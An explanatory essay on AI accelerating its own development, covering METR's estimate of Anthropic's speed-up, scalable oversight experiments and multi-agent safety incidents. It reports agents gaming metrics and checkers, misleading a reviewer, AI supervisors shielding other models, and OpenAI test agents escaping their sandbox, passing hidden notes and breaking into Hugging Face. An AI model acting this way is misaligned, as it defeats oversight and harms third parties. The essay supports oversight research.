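In a July 2026 post in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. The model depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Estimating r from history is hard because small errors matter so much. If efficiency and effort had each doubled ten times, r would be 1. If effort had instead doubled twelve times, r would be 0.83, and if it had doubled eight times, r would be 1.25. Research effort also includes both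 people and chips, which have grown together, so it is hard to tell which of them produced the improvement.

The main objection to this calculation is that AI research needs chips as well as thought, because researchers test their ideas by training models. If half the time in a research project goes on waiting for experiments to run, AIs that did the rest instantly would finish it only twice as fast. More efficient software helps somewhat, because an experiment of a given size then needs less computing power. But some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, so researchers have to test them at close to full size, and a thousand AIs with good ideas would still have to wait for the same chips.

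The number of chips is in fact growing, which relaxes the constraint and could let progress keep accelerating for a while even with r below 1, as long as companies add hardware fast enough. The value of r determines whether software progress could accelerate by itself, without new chip factories and power stations that people would notice.

### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, the computing power used to train models, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work. Anthropic turned down a small number of METR's requests for data. Brinsa's *Twice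 as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's records and what staff said.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Since then, they have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In other words, Anthropic made about as much progress in the last year as in the two years before it.

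Several of the most important points on that timeline come from models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026, which METR's report calls Models 2, 3 and 4. All three are above the old trend, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and then carried on at its old pace. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that one could argue this if the three models were left out. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they also account for the difference between METR's estimate and the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

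The confidence interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Any estimate of the pace of progress also depends on an assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. In a school exam, for example, a pupil who goes from 85% to 95% gains as many marks as one who goes from 50% to 60%, but may have learned much more if the last questions are very hard. When METR changed its assumption about difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

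When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first explanation would mean that 1.9 is too high, and the second would leave it largely unchanged.

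| How the pace of improvement was estimated | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, published with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other assumptions about the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR's overall judgement is also based on internal data and interviews, and its team did not fully agree on it. METR compared October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade. METR is much less sure about messier work, such as deciding which line of research to pursue. It also gives reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration, including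 signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

I would not quote the figure of two without its range, but some acceleration looks likely. Nearly all of the estimates are well above 1, and they come from an outside group, METR. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

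### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that training compute does not explain the change, because Anthropic's compute had not started growing faster than before. This makes the result more surprising, because the speedup would have to come from better methods. For example, if growth in compute and better methods each contributed half of Anthropic's earlier progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress while compute grew at the old rate.

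Something must therefore have sped up research a lot. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a big part in late 2025, and one employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. By October 2026, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

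If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, this means Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without AI's help, and AI supplied the other 0.8. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. To measure it properly, the company would have to take AI away from some of its research teams for several months and compare their progress with the rest, which a company racing its rivals is unlikely to do.

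The public also has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

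That is a real danger if the speed-up is dangerous, but outsiders cannot check whether METR weighed the hidden evidence well, and METR admits that this evidence often had more than one plausible interpretation. METR kept control of its conclusions, so there is no reason to think that Anthropic dictated them. The benchmark trend is better supported than the 80% figure, which depends much more on evidence that METR saw but cannot share.

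METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power for training or experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months. If that is right, it weakens the objection about queues for chips, at least for a year. But METR is not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis too.

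None of this shows whether r is above 1. A large enough supply of new AI labour would speed up research for a time even if every further improvement were much harder to find. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. We don't yet know whether it will. Better evidence would come from watching whether the pace of research rises again with each new internal model, after allowing for growth in staff and chips.

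### Why employees report much larger gains

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier when using Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered by clicking an emoji and people are bad at judging how long a job would have taken without help.

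The polls could be roughly right and still fit with METR's estimate. Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for writing code and five for waiting while a model trains. An AI that writes the code 12 times as fast cuts the coding to about ten hours but doesn't shorten the training. The project now takes about 5.4 days, so the researcher finishes it 1.8 times as fast, although she feels 12 times as fast while coding.

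Saving time on code can also change which experiments people run. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now test far more ideas. Some of those ideas will work, but the extra experiments also need chips, and running more experiments doesn't necessarily mean making more progress.

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the figure still implies that coding agents more than double the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

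In a simple economic model, eight times as much code can lead to twice as much research. If coding makes up a third of a researcher's work, and extra code becomes less useful as she produces more of it, her research output rises by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2. If coding makes up half of her work, her output rises by a factor of 2.8. Both results hold only if each line is as useful as it was in 2024. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, she has only four times as much useful code, and her output rises by a factor of 1.6 when coding is a third of her work.

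The share of code that AI writes is even weaker evidence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude writes a "large majority" of the company's merged code. For decades, compilers, which translate programmers' instructions into a form chips can run, have written nearly all the code that computers actually run, and nobody thinks they took over software development.

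### Anthropic's own warning line

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for the automation of AI research. As Cotra describes it, the threshold has two conditions. Overall capabilities must be advancing, or Anthropic must expect them to advance, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automation rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Rodriguez says that by that point Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

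In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automating research. It agreed that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe this way, but found the company's evidence on how near it was to automating research inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely, which is roughly what METR found later in the year.

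The next report, in August, again rated the risk from automated research as "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company sounded less convinced, partly because its best tests had become saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer show whether the models were improving.

The public version of that report described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private report.

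METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since stated in the filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

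The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial when the estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Because the threshold falls inside that range, the company is left to decide when it has crossed it. The result also depends on the baseline. METR measured against one 19-month period, while the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic had an earlier period of faster progress, the same pace in October would count as a smaller multiple. A safer rule would require the extra security and monitoring once a doubling was plausible rather than certain. That would cost Anthropic some money if the acceleration turned out to be 1.6.

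McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy. METR's review has already been useful because it showed that Anthropic privately believed it was closer to its threshold than readers of the public August report would have thought.

### What AI systems can do without help

Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people rather than from work AI did entirely by itself, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It is difficult to say how soon, because the available measurements of what AI can do alone don't agree very well.

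Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026, the company reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Its own models made the ratings, so it would be useful for people to check a sample. It is also unclear how important that 26% is, because AI will tend to take over the easiest work first, and the remaining work may include most of the decisions that determine whether a model is any good.

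Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027 and possibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This forecast assumes that the difficult parts of research will be automated about as quickly as the easy ones. A simple model that Kwa published in METR's *Notes* in February 2026, before Anthropic had reported this data, put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032. The two forecasts were made nine months apart by people who follow the subject closely, yet they differ by about five years, which suggests that the timing is very uncertain.

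OpenAI gave more direct figures in November 2026. On tasks of two to four hours, the share that its systems completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, with wide variation between kinds of task. At least for tasks of this length, these figures count against the technology writer Ramez Naam's argument in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, made in September, that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat.

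Still, if a system succeeds 46% of the time, someone has to check which attempts succeeded. Research also consists of many steps that depend on one another. If a project needs four such tasks in a row, and each succeeds or fails independently, an AI working alone would complete the project about 4% of the time, up from 0.3% in March. Doubling the success rate on single tasks made the four-step project 16 times as likely to succeed, so AI can go from useless to useful on long projects quite suddenly, even if its underlying ability improves gradually.

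Passing a test is also easier than producing something an expert would accept. METR's *Notes* compare the two on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs graded by automatic tests. The people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the passing repairs by recent AI agents. Much of this difference presumably comes from requirements the tests don't cover, such as keeping the code readable.

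Kirgis and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

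Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when a machine attempts their own question. Anthropic has also trained stronger models since. But the study examines something benchmarks largely miss, the ability to notice that a result is uninteresting or that an experiment doesn't answer the question. In both cases, this kind of judgement had replaced engineering as the obstacle.

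New tests may not resolve this soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A task that takes a skilled person three months costs far more to set and grade than one that takes an afternoon, because testers who want a human comparison have to pay people to do it too. By the time they have the results, there may be a newer model.

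### What people still do, and for how long

All this fits Dean Ball's weak form of recursion. People at AI companies still choose the goals, such as whether the next model should be better at biology or cheaper to run. They also decide which projects get the chips, approve releases, and can stop a training run, as OpenAI did in September 2026. McCandlish, summarizing METR's findings, says AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which strong recursion would require.

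The difference matters for human control because weak recursion can go very fast while people still make the important decisions. An architect who gets drawings in an hour instead of a month still decides what the building should look like. If this arrangement lasted, step 1 could happen without the other steps.

The journalist Kelsey Piper replied to this reassurance that AI companies *plan* to shrink the human part. Their public statements support her. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and the alignment of AI with human aims by March 2028. Anthropic measures how much of the work Claude leads, and the share is rising. Weak recursion describes how these companies worked in late 2026, but it would be a mistake to assume they intend to keep working that way.

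The companies' plans may fail, and companies that are raising money have reason to sound confident. An automated researcher could also keep working towards goals that people set. But the human role can shrink in practice without anyone formally removing it, as it did in the refund office. If 20 senior researchers at a laboratory review 100 proposals for experiments a week, each has five to read and can spend a day on each one. If AI researchers start submitting 2,000 proposals a week, each reviewer has 100 to read and about 24 minutes for each. The reviewers still allocate all the chips, but they will probably start asking another AI which proposals to approve.

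Approving releases is also a weaker form of control than it seems, because a model starts to affect its successors before the public can use it. METR dated the unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them, and the staff who reported the largest gains were using one of those models. A committee that meets only before a public launch would meet too late to decide whether a model should help build the next one. People would have to approve the model's internal use before it writes any code or runs any experiments for the next model.

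## Experiments in which AI systems supervise other AI systems

Step 2 begins when reviewers ask another AI which proposals to approve, and they have little choice because there is so much work to review. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform in August. If each agent took one action a minute and a person could check an action in ten seconds, one person could keep up with six agents, and Anthropic would need 5,000 people on duty at all times. Anthropic instead uses automated monitors to check the actions, while people supervise the work more broadly.

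Hiring more people would not help if they couldn't tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight methods are meant to solve this problem too. Researchers can't yet test these methods on systems that surpass people at everything, so they use stand-ins, such as a small AI model in place of the person and a larger one in place of the system being supervised.

### Helping a weaker supervisor

The simplest method is to give people an AI assistant. Anthropic's 2022 paper *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* found that people who could chat with an unreliable assistant did much better on difficult tasks than the assistant did alone or they did unaided. They apparently used its knowledge while catching some of its mistakes.

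In *critique*, one system looks for faults in another's work and shows them to the supervisor. Checking a reported fault is usually easier than finding it. A manager who would never spot the one bad line in a 10,000-line program may be able to confirm that line 4,212 charges customers twice.

In *debate*, two strong systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that two earlier studies of debate, by Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues (both 2024), found that interacting with a stronger system can make a weaker judge more accurate. Debate could still fail if the debaters worked together to deceive the judge, or if some false claims were easier to argue for than the truth.

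Other researchers have tested supervisors that get no help. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained stronger models from the GPT-4 family on labels produced by weaker models, including the incorrect labels. The stronger models consistently did better than their supervisors, probably because they already had most of the knowledge they needed and the labels mainly showed them what the task was. But they still performed far below their full ability.

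A common measure of success in these experiments is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (student's score if trained on correct answers − supervisor's score)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60% on a test, and the strong student would score 90% if it were trained on correct answers. If the student scores 67% after training on the supervisor's answers instead, it has recovered 7 of the 30 points, or about 23% of the gap.

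That was also the best result that two Anthropic researchers got in seven days of tuning four earlier methods, one of which trained the strong model to write critiques for the weak one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, then gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. In five days, for about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97, or a score of 89% in the example.

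This result from April 2026 didn't transfer well, although it looks like a near-solution. Wen and colleagues tried two of the ideas on new data. One worked on both mathematics and code, and the other failed on code. When they tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training systems, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics questions, for instance, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct, so they could ignore the weak supervisor.

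People chose the measure of success, and they could calculate it only because they had the correct answers. They wouldn't have those answers when supervising a system that knew more than anyone. The 0.97 is therefore better evidence that agents can raise a score that people have chosen than that a weak supervisor can reliably train a strong system.

### How oversight fares as the gap widens

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the supervised system becomes more capable than its supervisor. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. Each model played both roles, and its results gave it two Elo ratings for each game, like the ratings of chess players. If the opponent's rating is higher than the overseer's by d points, the overseer's chance of winning is

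1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

The chance is 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% when the opponent is 200 points ahead, and 9% when the opponent is 400 points ahead.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, to rise with general ability once it can, and to level off when it plays perfectly, as is possible in a simple game like noughts and crosses.

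The paper uses the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability, assuming the best number of intermediate supervisors.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | What improves more with general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) | Judging |
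| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% | Detection |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Planting the fault |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% | Preventing escape |

These numbers are poor, and debate is hardly better than the others, since a judge could do almost as well by tossing a coin. The last column is more encouraging because in three of the four games, extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent. If a company improved both by the same amount, the overseer's chances would rise. In the debates, more capable judges were more accurate on three of four sets of questions, while the debaters' ability to mislead them stayed much the same.

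Backdoor Code shows the opposite pattern, which is worrying because AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. But the smarter models won more often because more of their sabotaged programs otherwise worked properly. They were no better at hiding the faults.

The percentages shouldn't be used as forecasts for real systems. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to misbehave, planted some faults that would have been obvious to a person, and used models such as GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best. The more useful finding is that the results depend heavily on the task. A company might be able to rely on AI supervision to check factual answers long before it could rely on it to find sabotage.

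### A chain of supervisors

If a system is too capable for people to oversee directly, a company could supervise it through a chain of models. People check a model slightly more capable than they are, that model checks a slightly more capable one, and so on. Every check has to work, so if failures are independent, the probability that the whole chain works is the product of the probabilities for each check. A chain of five checks that are each 95% reliable works about 77% of the time. At 90% reliability per check, that falls to about 59%. For the whole chain to be 99% reliable, each of the five checks would have to be about 99.8% reliable.

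Smaller steps in capability make each link in a chain of overseers more reliable but require more links. Suppose the task is so much easier for overseers that one would be rated 600 points ahead of an equally capable opponent, and that each side's rating rises by one point for every point of its general ability. An overseer directly supervising a system 800 points more capable would then be 200 points behind and would succeed 24% of the time.

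| Links in the chain | Chance that each link holds | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 91% | 68% |
| 10 | 95% | 61% |

The chain helps a great deal, but even the best one fails about a third of the time, and adding more steps to it makes failure more likely. Engels and colleagues find that if the task favours the opponent when the overseer and opponent are equally capable, a chain doesn't help and a single step appears best.

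Real failures may not be independent. This could make a chain more reliable, because if five links each hold 95% of the time and all fail on the same occasions, the chain holds 95% of the time instead of 77%. But shared failures make it less useful for a company to have several checkers review the same work in the hope that at least one will notice a problem. Three independent checkers that each miss 10% of faults will together miss one fault in a thousand. If half of the faults each one misses are also missed by the other two, they will together miss about 5%, or 50 times as many.

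### Why related models may fail together

Copies of one model have the same training, and models from one company often share much of theirs. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) gives some evidence of how alike copies can be. It put agents running on seven models into teams where they could cheat, with a teammate that stayed silent, behaved honestly or cheated. None of the 180 agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 cheated and all 180 running on GPT-5.6 Sol did, so asking a second copy of either model what it would do adds almost no information.

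In contrast, DeepSeek V4 Pro agents cheated 45% of the time with an honest teammate and 98% with a cheating one. A supervisor this easily influenced might copy bad behavior from the systems it supervises.

Copies can also fail to notice the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which human reviewers found invented or unsupported claims in AI-written manuscripts that had passed automated review. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors like these could make automated safety research fail even if no AI is trying to sabotage it, because the results would look convincing to both people and agents.

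An AI supervisor might also favour other AI systems. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports research suggesting that AI managers may inflate their reviews of other agents when a bad review could get those agents shut down. Buying the supervisor from a different developer could reduce shared blind spots, but it might not remove this favouritism.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes from cases that include OpenAI agents' attack on another company that a group of AI agents may misbehave even if each agent behaves perfectly on its own. Anderson also warns that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies of an agent.

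### AI systems that do safety research

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 as safety researchers. The agents had to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their results.

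The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour, including on tests the agents had never seen, and also worked on larger models. Chen and colleagues compared them with ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair, because the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to be partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score by two points, the top method would look about five points better than it was. The unseen tests are better evidence. They support the claim that the methods worked, but not that the agents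 were better researchers than the people.

The monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight, an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. The monitor ran on the same model as the research agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. If it caught only half the cheating, the real figure would be about 5%, and its records alone would not show this.

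One safeguard was an operating system block that stopped the agents from reading the unseen tests. It didn't depend on an AI's judgement, so the agents couldn't have got around it by persuasion. Chen and colleagues also made each agent write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results. This let people understand a method without rerunning it, which matters because the agents produced far more methods than anyone could have rerun.

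In a separate trial, which resembles one link in the chain, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full safety training. That is impressive for an automated process that used about 2,400 training examples. But the two models were only two points apart on the capabilities index, and another AI tool carried out the audit, so the trial provides little evidence about wider capability gaps or problems the audit missed.

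People chose the ten problems and the tests for them. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the results extend to research where success is hard to measure, such as working out whether a model is withholding information.

### A hundred agents and an unread complaints box

Google DeepMind created a simulated mathematics conference in which a hundred AI agents worked on 71 problems. Clark (2026) summarizes the resulting paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, in *Import AI 472*. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read one another's accepted proofs. They were told not to cheat and warned that the organizers would detect it.

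The warning was untrue in practice. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) explains that the automatic checker didn't fully test whether a proof established what it was supposed to. After about an hour, when the agents had solved 37 problems, one of them found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing. The system put every accepted proof in the shared library, so other agents could copy the trick. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

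Nine agents used the trick without hesitation, and another five held back at first, then joined in. Some of these decided that the warning must be a bluff, since they could see fraudulent proofs being accepted. Others saw that honest work was no longer worthwhile, because a problem disappeared from the pool as soon as anyone got credit for it. But 24 agents refused to cheat and tried to stop it by warning their peers, filing bug reports and suggesting fixes. The other 62 didn't notice.

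All hundred agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet some cheated and others objected, so copies of one model don't always act alike. They had seen different things and were at different points in their work when the trick spread. More agents objected than cheated, which is a good sign for AI supervision, but the objectors couldn't remove false proofs or suspend the agents that cheated. They could complain to the organizers, but nobody was reading the complaints during the run.

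Dion Hinchcliffe, who wrote Frontier's analysis, takes the unread complaints as a sign that some AI systems already move too fast for people to supervise their individual actions. Although that may be true elsewhere, this case is weaker evidence for it than he suggests. Twenty-seven minutes is long enough for one person to read a complaint, look at a suspicious proof and pause the experiment, but the organizers had not put anyone on duty to do so.

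Speed would matter more on a larger scale. If 24% of 30,000 agents each sent one complaint an hour, a company would need 120 people, each reading one a minute, to keep up with the 7,200 complaints. It would probably use AI to sort them, and people would again depend on a system's judgement about what they needed to see.

The people who designed the conference also chose a poor standard of success. They wanted real proofs but rewarded anything the checker accepted. Agents that understood this difference could exploit it or report it, but they couldn't correct it themselves.

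### A shop with an AI manager

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI shopkeeper named Claudius sold snacks and other goods to staff in the company's office. Claudius had lost money in an earlier trial, partly because customers kept persuading it to give them discounts, so Anthropic added an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash to impose some discipline.

After Cash arrived as manager, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also lost revenue. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash approved about eight times as often as it refused.

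The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic thought this might have happened in spite of the manager, Cash. Anthropic had also upgraded the models, given Claudius, the shopkeeper, better tools and required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considered those procedures among its most effective changes. Unlike a checklist, Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, including a tendency to please customers.

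People had to step in when both systems missed a problem. Claudius and Cash were ready to accept an engineer's proposal for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until another employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. People had also stepped in before Cash became chief executive. Claudius mistook a vote on what to name the new chief executive for a vote on who would get the job, and announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected. The people running the trial had to take the job back and give it to Cash, as they had planned.

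Cash set sales targets for Claudius, but Anthropic decided the shop's purpose and reviewed all of its accounts, so it knew that the shop was giving away no less money despite offering fewer discounts. The models have since improved, and a newer manager might refuse more requests. It would still be hard to judge the manager's performance if the only report came from the manager itself.

### Keeping the standard in human hands

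In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, the engineer Rahul Chandel argues that companies should build rules into software because legal reviews that take weeks can't keep up with systems that make millions of decisions a second. A reader objected that this puts the governance inside the system it is meant to govern. The reply was that people would still write the rules, and the software would stop and call a person in difficult cases.

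That arrangement is reasonable for rules that people can state exactly, such as a £50 limit on refunds. It works less well for a rule like "don't mislead the reviewer", because the software has to judge what counts as misleading, and a system that judges this badly will also misjudge when to call for help.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose the tests, agents should search for methods that do well on them, and people should then refine the results. They also suggest research that would automate some of the people's work, including a model that predicts kinds of bad behaviour nobody has yet written a test for, and software that turns a few examples of a new problem into a test. Both could be very useful, since new models may develop problems faster than people can write tests for them. But if closely related models predicted the problems, wrote the tests, made the repairs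 and monitored the work, one shared blind spot could affect all four stages.

People can find out whether an AI supervisor is missing things by checking a random sample of the work it approves. If 5% of that work is bad, a person who checks 60 items has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one, whether the supervisor has approved a thousand items or a billion. This works only if she can recognize bad work and the problems are fairly common. If one approved action in 10,000 were disastrous, she would have to check about 30,000 to have the same chance of finding one.

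## When agents exceeded their instructions: who noticed and who stopped them

Checking an agent's work protects people only if someone can stop the agent when the check reveals a problem. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems, though nobody had told them to. These incidents are directly relevant to step 3.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether its models can find and use security flaws. The agents were supposed to work on sealed-off computers, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help with the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

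Warning signs had been appearing for two months. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in software they shared, at first because one of them needed a file it couldn't get. By 26 May some had broken the rules by reaching the internet, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared software as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

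A week later, the agents' activity knocked the shared software offline, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the software down on 5 July, repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Responders had seen the message board in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or understand its significance. The day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet again and started a new board.

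Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach's summary of the company's timeline. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitors raised another alert on 19 July, this time about agents' activity inside its own network. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI went public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

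California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, whereas OpenAI describes an internal alert. No court has tested the allegation. Even by OpenAI's own account, the alert was about OpenAI's computers, and Hugging Face had found, stopped and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

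The attack was small enough for people to follow. Dubach adds up 17,613 recorded actions, which one person could read in about 49 hours at ten seconds each. But it was hard to know where to look among everything else the agents were doing. OpenAI also believes the automated safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. It had switched some of them off so that the test would show the models' full ability.

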